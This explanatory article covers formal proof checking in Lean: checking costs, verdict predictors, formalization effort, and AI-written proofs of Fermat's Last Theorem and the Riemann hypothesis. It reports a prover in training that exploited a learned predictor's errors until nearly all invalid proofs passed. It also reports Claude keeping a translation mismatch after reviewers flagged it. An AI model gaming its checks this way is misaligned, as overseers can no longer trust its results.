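Running 8,192 checks at 3.2 seconds each on 64 workers takes 8,192 × 3.2 / 64 = 410 seconds, or about 7 minutes. The 3.2 seconds comes from finished, valid proofs, but proofs by a model in training can be much slower to check.

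Milikic, Bamas and colleagues (2026) measured checking time while training a prover with 8 billion parameters, in *Learning Lean Feedback for Efficient Proof-Candidate Evaluation on GPUs*. Their 64 workers took about 420 seconds to check 1,024 attempts, which is about 26 seconds of worker time per attempt. They also timed the Kimina server on 10,000 proofs from the collection its developers had used. It took about three times as long per proof as in the developers' test, but the hardware, choice of proofs and handling of timeouts all differed.

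| Assumption | Worker time per proof | 64 workers | 640 workers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimina developers' test | 3.2 s | 7 min | 41 s |
| Milikic and colleagues' test of Kimina | 10.5 s | 22 min | 2 min |
| Attempts by a model in training | 26 s | 56 min | 6 min |
| Every attempt reaches a 60-second limit | 60 s | 128 min | 13 min |

Kimina-Prover's developers reported using 640 processor cores for checking. But the last column's assumption that ten times as many workers are ten times as fast is optimistic, because a batch can't finish before its slowest proof. In a separate test by Milikic and colleagues, going from 32 to 64 workers raised throughput by 15%, and going to 96 added less than 1%. Slow proofs could also make the estimate of 56 minutes too high, because in a batch of 8,192 the other workers have more proofs to check while the slow ones finish.

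The batch would take about 88 hours at comparator's measured rate of 0.026 proofs per second, with four running at once. Comparator therefore makes more sense for checking final results than for checking every attempt in training.

A stricter time limit speeds up a batch but rejects some correct proofs. The same team took 870 attempts that had timed out at 60 seconds and gave them up to 600 seconds. Of the 797 that then finished, 463 (58%) were valid and would have counted as failures in training. Cutting the limit to 13 seconds reduced the checking time from 420 to 90 seconds, but the trained model proved 59.8% of miniF2F problems on the first try, compared with 62.4% under the 60-second limit.

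The team instead trained other models to predict Lean's verdicts. While Lean checks a batch of proofs, these models assess the same proofs on GPUs that would otherwise be idle. After about 90 seconds, the system keeps the verdicts Lean has returned, which cover around 43% of the proofs, and uses predictions for the rest. This shortened each training step from 1,050 to 720 seconds, and the resulting model scored 62.2%, almost the same as one trained with Lean alone.

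The predictions have no formal guarantee, though, and they got worse as the prover learned. The predictors accepted 18% of invalid proofs at step 25 of training and 29% by step 250. A much smaller predictor eventually accepted 99.6%, apparently because the prover had learned to exploit its mistakes. The team checked every proof in the final tests with Lean, so the predictors' mistakes didn't inflate the reported scores.

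### Confusing errors, missing definitions and old code

Lean's error messages give the place where a proof failed, but often not the mathematical reason. In their paper on predicting verdicts, Milikic and colleagues show this failed attempt to solve a simple equation:

```lean
example (x : ℝ) (h₀ : 3 / 2 / 3 = x / 10) : x = 5 := by
  have h₁ : 3 / 2 / 3 = 1 / 2 := by norm_num
  rw [h₁] at h₀
```

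Lean reports that it can't find 3 / 2 / 3 in `h₀`, although the expression appears there. Nothing in `h₁` specifies real numbers, so Lean treats 3, 2 and 1 as natural numbers, for which division rounds down. Both sides of `h₁` are therefore 0, and Lean accepts the equation, but it can't use a fact about natural numbers to rewrite an equation about real numbers. Writing `(3 : ℝ) / 2 / 3` in `h₁` fixes the problem, and `linarith` can then finish the proof. A reader who didn't know this rule might look for a mistake in the arithmetic.

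Missing definitions are a bigger obstacle in research mathematics. *AutoformBench* (Cabannes, 2026) contains 341 tasks from 24 advanced sources. Mathematicians with Lean experience wrote the formal statements, and an AI agent must translate the written proofs into Lean, building any definitions and lemmas that Mathlib lacks. Success depended more on this supporting work than on the area of mathematics.

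Even short papers can require many formal definitions and theorems. Milikić and colleagues used LeanFlow to formalize a paper on Pythagorean triples and another on the Cramér–Wold theorem, under which the probabilities of all half-spaces determine a probability distribution. The finished projects contained 83 and 114 definitions and theorems.

Lean and Mathlib also change often, and a new version can rename a theorem or remove an option that an old proof uses. Xin and colleagues took 5,000 test proofs from a collection already converted to a newer version of Lean, and 287 of them (5.7%) still failed to compile. AXLE can repair some common breakages, such as settings that no longer exist, and it offers several versions of Lean and Mathlib.

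Staying with one version keeps old proofs working, but it rules out anything added to Mathlib since. In experiments in 2026, Milikic, Bamas and colleagues used a version of Lean from January 2025 to match their training data. A model trained on old proofs may write commands that a current version rejects.

### What it costs a mathematician

Taylor took a Lean course in autumn 2025 and estimates, in *Lean for the working mathematician* (2026), that about 10 hours of class time were enough to later check with confidence that AI-written formalizations matched the research papers. In February 2026, a collaborator suggested having language models write the Lean code, and within a month two of their joint papers were in Lean. The work was difficult at first and the code was very poor, but the work has since become much easier and the code much better. More than a dozen colleagues have now also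 verified papers.

Taylor also uses Lean while a paper is in progress. A paper of more than 100 pages on differential equations often divides into five or six nearly independent parts, and a mistake in one can ruin the whole paper. Verifying a part once it is finished makes it safer to take risks with the others.

Ten hours is one person's estimate, and Taylor had collaborators who knew Lean and already understood the papers. The estimate doesn't measure how many subtle mistakes such a reader would miss. Some subtle mistakes had survived human review in the dataset of *Annals of Mathematics* theorems.

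In *A Beginner’s Guide on How to Autoformalize Mathematics in Lean*, Liehr, Muñoz-Lahoz and Taylor say that learning to read Lean takes much less time than learning to write proofs in it. Their group practised with a game in which a model wrote two Lean versions of a theorem, one correct and one with a subtle error, and the players had to find the error. The guide's basic prompts are for papers under 150 pages that rely on nothing outside Mathlib.

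Armstrong (2026), in *Autoformalization is now very easy*, recommends a $200-a-month subscription from Anthropic or OpenAI, and ideally both. Formalizing a 145-page paper took about 36 hours and produced 270,000 lines of Lean. In Armstrong's setup, one agent coordinates up to 12 others. A cheap model writes much of the code and gets about 80% of it right, and stronger models fix the rest. The agents compile Lean code in parallel, so one or two large projects can slow down even a server with many processors.

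After LeanFlow had prepared the formal statements, the open-weight model Kimi-K2.6 needed 1,043 calls to prove everything in the Pythagorean paper and 1,278 for the Cramér–Wold paper, or about 23 and 33 Swiss francs at the team's pay-per-use rates. GPT-5.5 needed 258 and 495 calls. LeanFlow gives the model one theorem at a time and records failed attempts. Without these features, Kimi-K2.6 reached the limit of 2,000 calls on both papers without finishing, while GPT-5.5 still completed both.

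Kappelmann, Schäffeler and colleagues (2026), in *Just Type It in Isabelle!*, counted human work too. They studied an algorithm that Isabelle uses to decide which type labels to print, so that a printed formula keeps its meaning when Isabelle reads it back. A person spent about five days writing a proof that the algorithm works. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote another for $70, with two hours of computing and a day of human review. Claude then translated both proofs into Isabelle:

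| Written proof | Lines of Isabelle | Cost of the translation |
|---|---|---|
| By a person | 1,938 | $139 |
| By Claude | 2,071 | $140 |

Nobody on the team wrote any Isabelle code, but people had to review both translations more than once. In an early translation of Claude's proof, the main results applied to anything that met certain assumptions, and Claude hadn't shown that the algorithm met them. The translation of the human proof assumed facts about a function before defining it, which could have allowed a contradiction, although the proof didn't use one. A smaller mismatch in the translation of Claude's proof remained after reviewers repeatedly pointed it out.

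Claude also misread Isabelle's responses when a proof method ran without stopping, and a person had to correct the misunderstanding. In a later experiment, the team told Claude to build on an existing Isabelle library, but Claude copied parts of it instead of importing it. Kappelmann and colleagues say that reducing computing cost and human feedback is still a key challenge.

### Projects with tens of millions of lines

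Very large projects strain the checking tools. AXLE's public service normally accepts only single files that import Mathlib, so its operators have to set up larger projects in advance. External kernels don't yet scale to the largest projects either. According to de Moura, Mathlib has 2.5 million lines, while a project on the Courtade–Kumar theorem, a result in information theory, has more than 50 million. Some Lean users are proposing libraries of over a billion lines.

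Kernel speed is probably not the main obstacle. If checking time grew in proportion to the number of lines, con-leche would need about 33 minutes for 50 million lines (100 seconds × 50/2.5). But an external kernel can't start until Lean has exported the whole project as data, which the kernel then has to read.

De Moura names two remedies that the Lean FRO is working on. Binary export formats should make the exported files smaller and faster to read. With incremental checking, an external kernel would keep its earlier results and, after a lemma changes, recheck only that lemma and whatever depends on it.

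## What happened when research proofs were checked this way?

In late 2026, outside mathematicians reran Lean's checks on AI-written proofs of Fermat's Last Theorem and the Riemann hypothesis and found no errors. OpenAI released hundreds of papers in October, but fewer than half came with Lean code, and some of that code proves less than the paper does.

### Four questions to ask about a Lean proof

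Buzzard's November post on Xena is for readers who hear that a theorem must be right because Lean checked it. He recommends asking four questions first, particularly if AI wrote the code:

1. Does the formal statement match the theorem in the paper?
2. Does the code compile?
3. Does it prove that statement, using only the expected axioms?
4. Does a second kernel accept the proof?

The first question usually needs a person who can read Lean. A computer can answer the other three.

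Artificial Wasteland's *The Footprint Moved* describes how the owners of a website used these questions to check 26 Lean files behind their own pages. Six kernels accepted all 26, but two files no longer compiled with the newest version of Lean, and eight theorems depended on an axiom that the pages hadn't listed. Thirteen written statements claimed more than the files proved.

The axiom problem was harmless. In one example, Lean 4.35.0 lists two axioms for a one-line theorem about even numbers, and Lean 4.36.0 also lists `Classical.choice`. The theorem hadn't changed, but the newer version uses a different proof of a basic fact it relies on. `Classical.choice` is one of Lean's three standard axioms, so the theorem is as trustworthy as before. The thirteen exaggerated statements were a real problem, and no kernel could have detected them.

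### Fermat's Last Theorem

Wiles presented a proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in June 1993. Two months into the checking, a reviewer's question exposed a serious gap. Wiles took about a year to fix it, with help from Richard Taylor. The corrected proof appeared in 1995, and mathematicians have accepted it since. Anthropic's project in August 2026 therefore tested whether AI could translate a long and difficult proof that people already trusted.

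According to Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat’s Last Theorem*, dozens of Claude agents worked for 11 days and generated about six billion tokens. People gave occasional advice about priorities, but the only Lean they wrote was the one-line statement of the theorem. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat’s Last Theorem in Lean* counts 29,511 theorems and about 533,000 smaller lemmas in the finished proof. About 2.5 million of the proof's 13 million lines are automatically generated boilerplate.

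The agents used Prove2Me to divide the work. This platform stores each theorem's statement separately from its proof, so an agent could use a statement before anyone had proved it, and many agents could work at once. Agents also reviewed one another's statements before trying to prove them, which caught several false ones. About an hour and a half before the end, one agent realized that it had approved a false lemma. It had assumed that two maps must be equal if multiplying each by r gives the same result. The same reasoning fails on a clock face, where doubling 3 o'clock and doubling 9 o'clock both give 6 o'clock. Such a mistake wastes time, but the kernel would reject any attempted proof of the false lemma.

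Checking theorems one at a time leaves another possible gap. Suppose two entries on the platform each rely on the other:

```lean
theorem entry_A (B : (0 : ℕ) = 1) : (0 : ℕ) = 1 := B
theorem entry_B (A : (0 : ℕ) = 1) : (0 : ℕ) = 1 := A
```

Lean accepts both, because each correctly derives its conclusion from its assumption. But a system that counted each assumption as proved by the other entry would wrongly conclude that 0 = 1. For this reason, when Prove2Me marked Fermat's Last Theorem as proved, one of the agents told the team that the result still needed a full recheck. The plan was to recompile everything from source, match each proof to its statement, and check that no dependencies were circular.

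The finished proof passes all four of Buzzard's tests. Comparator confirmed that its statement is the same as Mathlib's statement of the theorem. The proof uses only the three standard axioms, and nanoda also accepted it.

Compiling the proof was the hardest check for an outsider to run. Buzzard's computer ran out of memory, and he told Anthropic that he couldn't vouch for the proof until he saw it compile. Anthropic then gave him access to a machine with 96 cores and 500 GB of memory. Buzzard reports in Xena's *FLT* (2026) that even on that machine, the code took nearly 20 times as long to compile as Mathlib. He also ran comparator, which accepted the proof.

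Buzzard adds that Anthropic's main argument covers only prime exponents of 17 or more. That is enough, because other people had already formalized the remaining cases. Every whole number above 2 is divisible by 4 or by an odd prime p. If n = pm, a solution for n would also give a solution for p:

(xᵐ)ᵖ + (yᵐ)ᵖ = (zᵐ)ᵖ.

So it is enough to rule out solutions for 4 and for every odd prime. Mathlib already had a proof for 4, and an earlier Lean project had covered all "regular" primes, which include every odd prime below 37. If a case had been missing, Lean would not have accepted the final theorem.

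Buzzard thinks mathematicians learn essentially nothing new about Fermat's Last Theorem from the project. He was already 99.9% sure that the proof was right, and most number theorists were completely sure. He is more excited that the same methods could later check recent papers, including those that rely on results "known to the experts" that nobody has written down.

### OpenAI's 722 papers

By contrast, hardly anyone had studied the proofs in OpenAI's October release. Buzzard says around 45% of the 722 papers, or about 325, came with some Lean code. He also counts 290 theorems with code. The two figures would be consistent if, for example, some papers share a theorem.

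For around 38 of the 290 theorems (13%), the code doesn't state the paper's main result. One paper claims to prove Lech's multiplicity conjecture, an algebra question open since 1960, but the main theorem in its Lean code is only the paper's Corollary 5.4. Buzzard considers the corollary impressive in itself. His impression is that OpenAI published before some of the formal proofs were complete. theHigherGeometer (2026), writing on the social network Mathstodon, believes that the code for a paper on the homotopy hypothesis also doesn't state that paper's main result.

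Lean hasn't confirmed those 38 results, but they may still be correct. Even when the main statement matches, Lean may not have checked the paper's own argument, as the comparison of OpenAI's two Navier–Stokes proofs showed.

OpenAI withdrew three papers because of a sign error, and none of the three had Lean code. The papers with code are probably more reliable, but the three withdrawals are weak evidence for this. About 55% of the papers had no code, so three papers chosen at random would all lack it about 17% of the time (0.55³). If the three papers shared one mistake, the evidence is even weaker.

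In mid-November, Buzzard wrote that nobody had yet systematically checked the whole release against his questions. He had no reason to expect failures, and anyone with a suitable computer could run the tests.

The first question still matters for major results. In December, OpenAI posted six papers on the smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture, which says, roughly, that any space with the same overall shape as a four-dimensional sphere also has the same smooth structure, meaning that calculus works the same way on both. GeekRadar's *OpenAI’s four-dimensional Poincaré claim hinges on one sphere. What did Lean check?* (2026) reports that Lean accepted a proof of one counterexample. That is enough to disprove the conjecture, but it can't establish the papers' further claim that there are infinitely many such spaces.

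### The Riemann hypothesis

On November 20, Levent Alpöge of Anthropic released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with Claude. It was about 17 million lines of Lean, with no accompanying paper. According to *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026), the written versions ran to more than 250,000 pages. The Lean check was therefore almost the only reason for anyone else to believe the result.

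The hypothesis concerns the zeta function, which takes a complex number s and is closely connected to the distribution of prime numbers. The function is 0 at −2, −4, −6 and so on. The hypothesis says that at every other zero, the real part of s is 1/2. With its conditions slightly rearranged, Mathlib's version is:

```lean
def RH : Prop :=
  ∀ s : ℂ, riemannZeta s = 0 → s ≠ 1 →
    (¬∃ n : ℕ, s = -2 * (n + 1)) → s.re = 1 / 2
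```

The condition on n excludes the known zeros, since n = 0, 1, 2 gives −2, −4, −6. The condition `s ≠ 1` is needed because the zeta function is undefined at 1, but Mathlib has to assign it a value there.

This made Buzzard's first question unusually easy to answer. People had written the definition and experts had reviewed it as part of Mathlib, whereas the classification of finite simple groups depends on thousands of lines of newer definitions. The Lean community blog's *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified the proof one day after its release and went through the four questions.

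Dozens of people had compiled the code and produced the same exported proof. Volunteers wrote a challenge file that imported only Mathlib and stated the hypothesis, and comparator and con-leche both confirmed that Alpöge's theorem matched the statement in that file. Several kernels then checked the exported proof.

Andrew Sutherland of MIT also checked whether the copy of Mathlib that comes with the proof had been altered. Someone could change that copy, for example by weakening the definition of the hypothesis, while leaving the proof's own files looking normal. Sutherland (2026), in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, reports that all 8,322 compiled Mathlib files were byte-for-byte identical to the official ones. The table shows the status of his kernel checks on the evening of the release.

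| Kernel | Result on November 20 |
|---|---|
| Lean's kernel, on the compiled files | Accepted all 175,187 |
| Lean's kernel, on the exported proof | Still running |
| nanoda | Accepted in 28 minutes with 80 threads |
| con-leche, newest version | Accepted in 3 minutes 15 seconds with 64 threads |
| con-leche and con-ron, versions included with Lean 4.36.0 | Gave no verdict |
| Lean4Lean | Accepted all files, five of them after a higher step limit |

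The older versions of con-leche and con-ron stopped because they didn't support one kind of type in the proof, not because they had found a mistake. The newer con-leche handled that type, and by the time of the certification the next day, con-ron had accepted the proof too.

Michael Rubinstein of the University of Waterloo ran a separate set of checks. Rubinstein (2026), in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, reports that all the files compiled, the proof used only the three standard axioms, and Lean's kernel and nanoda both accepted it. Rubinstein and Sutherland each ran their checks with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, but the verdicts come from the kernels, and both men published their results for others to compare.

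The release also proves the generalized hypothesis for Dirichlet L-functions, a family of functions similar to zeta. *The Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, an interactive map of the code, explains that two short files contain everything the release claims to prove. One defines four propositions, and the other proves them along with Mathlib's version of the Riemann hypothesis. The remaining 175,185 files are all part of the proof. Anyone relying on the generalized result has to read those four definitions but can ignore almost everything else. Rubinstein's verification page explains why the definitions express the intended claims.

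On November 25, Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic posted a version of about 76,000 lines that they had written with Claude. It proves the same five statements in less than 1/200 of the space. Rubinstein ran comparator on it with all six kernels, and after five hours every one had accepted it. His computers didn't allow comparator's sandbox, but Sutherland ran the same check in a sandbox and got the same result.

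### Twenty work-years and eleven days

The formal proof of the Kepler conjecture took 20 work-years and came to about 500,000 lines, or 25,000 lines per work-year. Claude averaged nearly 1.2 million lines per day on Fermat's Last Theorem.

These rates greatly exaggerate the difference, because AI-written proofs can contain a lot of unnecessary code, as the short version of the Riemann proof shows most clearly. About 7% of the Fermat proof, not counting boilerplate, came from attempts that Anthropic had abandoned. The agents also had Mathlib, which didn't exist when Hales's team finished, and they adapted 106 files from two earlier projects on Fermat's Last Theorem.

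The sphere-packing problem in 24 dimensions is a closer comparison. Hales writes that the company Math Inc. announced an AI-written formal proof of this result in March 2026, about a week after announcing one for eight dimensions. The 24-dimensional proof was also about 500,000 lines long at first, and later editing cut it to about 200,000.

The saving in human labour is still enormous. But people who spent years writing a formal proof came to know it in detail, whereas someone can run a kernel on 17 million lines without learning the mathematics.

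### Is it enough to know that a proof is correct?

Hales values mathematics above all because it is consistent and because science and civilization can rely on it. On this view, a formal check supplies most of what other people need from a proof. For example, many published theorems assume the Riemann hypothesis, and they now hold without that assumption, whether or not their authors understand Alpöge's argument.

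In Proofs and Prompts' *Human skepticism and formal verification* (2026), Benjamin Friedman, a mathematician in Montreal, says that he believes results verified in Lean, but that this is "basically an appeal to authority". He says he doesn't know that OpenAI's results are true until he has studied them and convinced himself.

Friedman starts with Descartes, who resolved to accept nothing until he was entirely convinced of it. That standard is too strict for everyday life, where the senses can mislead, but Friedman thinks mathematicians can meet it because they study abstract objects. He also draws on the philosopher Catarina Dutilh Novaes, who describes a deductive proof as a dialogue between someone who makes a claim and a sceptic who resists it. Lean works very well in the sceptic's role, but people who doubt a claim themselves also improve their understanding. Friedman's example is that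 a straight line meets a circle in at most two points. Anyone who tries to picture a third point soon sees why there can't be one, and a certificate doesn't give a reader that experience.

Friedman is right that a kernel's check doesn't explain a theorem. The complaint about authority is less convincing, because mathematicians have always accepted most theorems without checking them. Few people who were completely sure of Fermat's Last Theorem had gone through the whole proof, and the rest relied on the experts who had. With Lean they rely on programs instead, and anyone with a large enough computer can rerun them.

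Another claimed proof, released the same day as Alpöge's, showed how useful this can be. According to Torres, a 940-page draft by Alessandro Masullo, written without AI, also claimed to prove the Riemann hypothesis. Readers using AI models reported problems in it within hours. The draft was far easier to read than 17 million lines of Lean, but readers had to find its mistakes themselves.

Friedman also objects to calling a problem "solved" on the day a company publishes its answer, before other mathematicians have had a chance to check it. The objection is strong for the OpenAI papers, most of which had no Lean code. For the Riemann hypothesis, the outside checks took about a day.

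Understanding the proof will take much longer. Rubinstein has begun a guide to it with help from Claude, Codex and Gemini, and the second draft has 265 pages. It derives the Riemann hypothesis from one main inequality about prime powers, then reduces that inequality to 13 further claims. The Lean code proves these claims, but the guide doesn't fully prove any of them. Torres quotes the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, who expects the proof to stand but thinks it will take years to extract its ideas.

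Some enthusiasts want to go much further and formalize all known mathematics. Hales describes one project whose founder talks of a trillion lines of code. In *How to Formalize All of Mathematics*, Avigad, Buzzard and colleagues (2026) support the goal but warn that rushing it would at best waste resources and more likely cause lasting damage.

The Fermat proof shows how much work can remain after a successful check. Anthropic acknowledges that the code isn't yet in a form that could be accepted into Mathlib. Buzzard is continuing his own work on the theorem, for which he has £1 million over five years. He promised his funders that he would add basic definitions from modern number theory to Mathlib and create a document that lets people explore the modern proof. He doubts that Anthropic, whose agents formalized an older proof, will create such a document.
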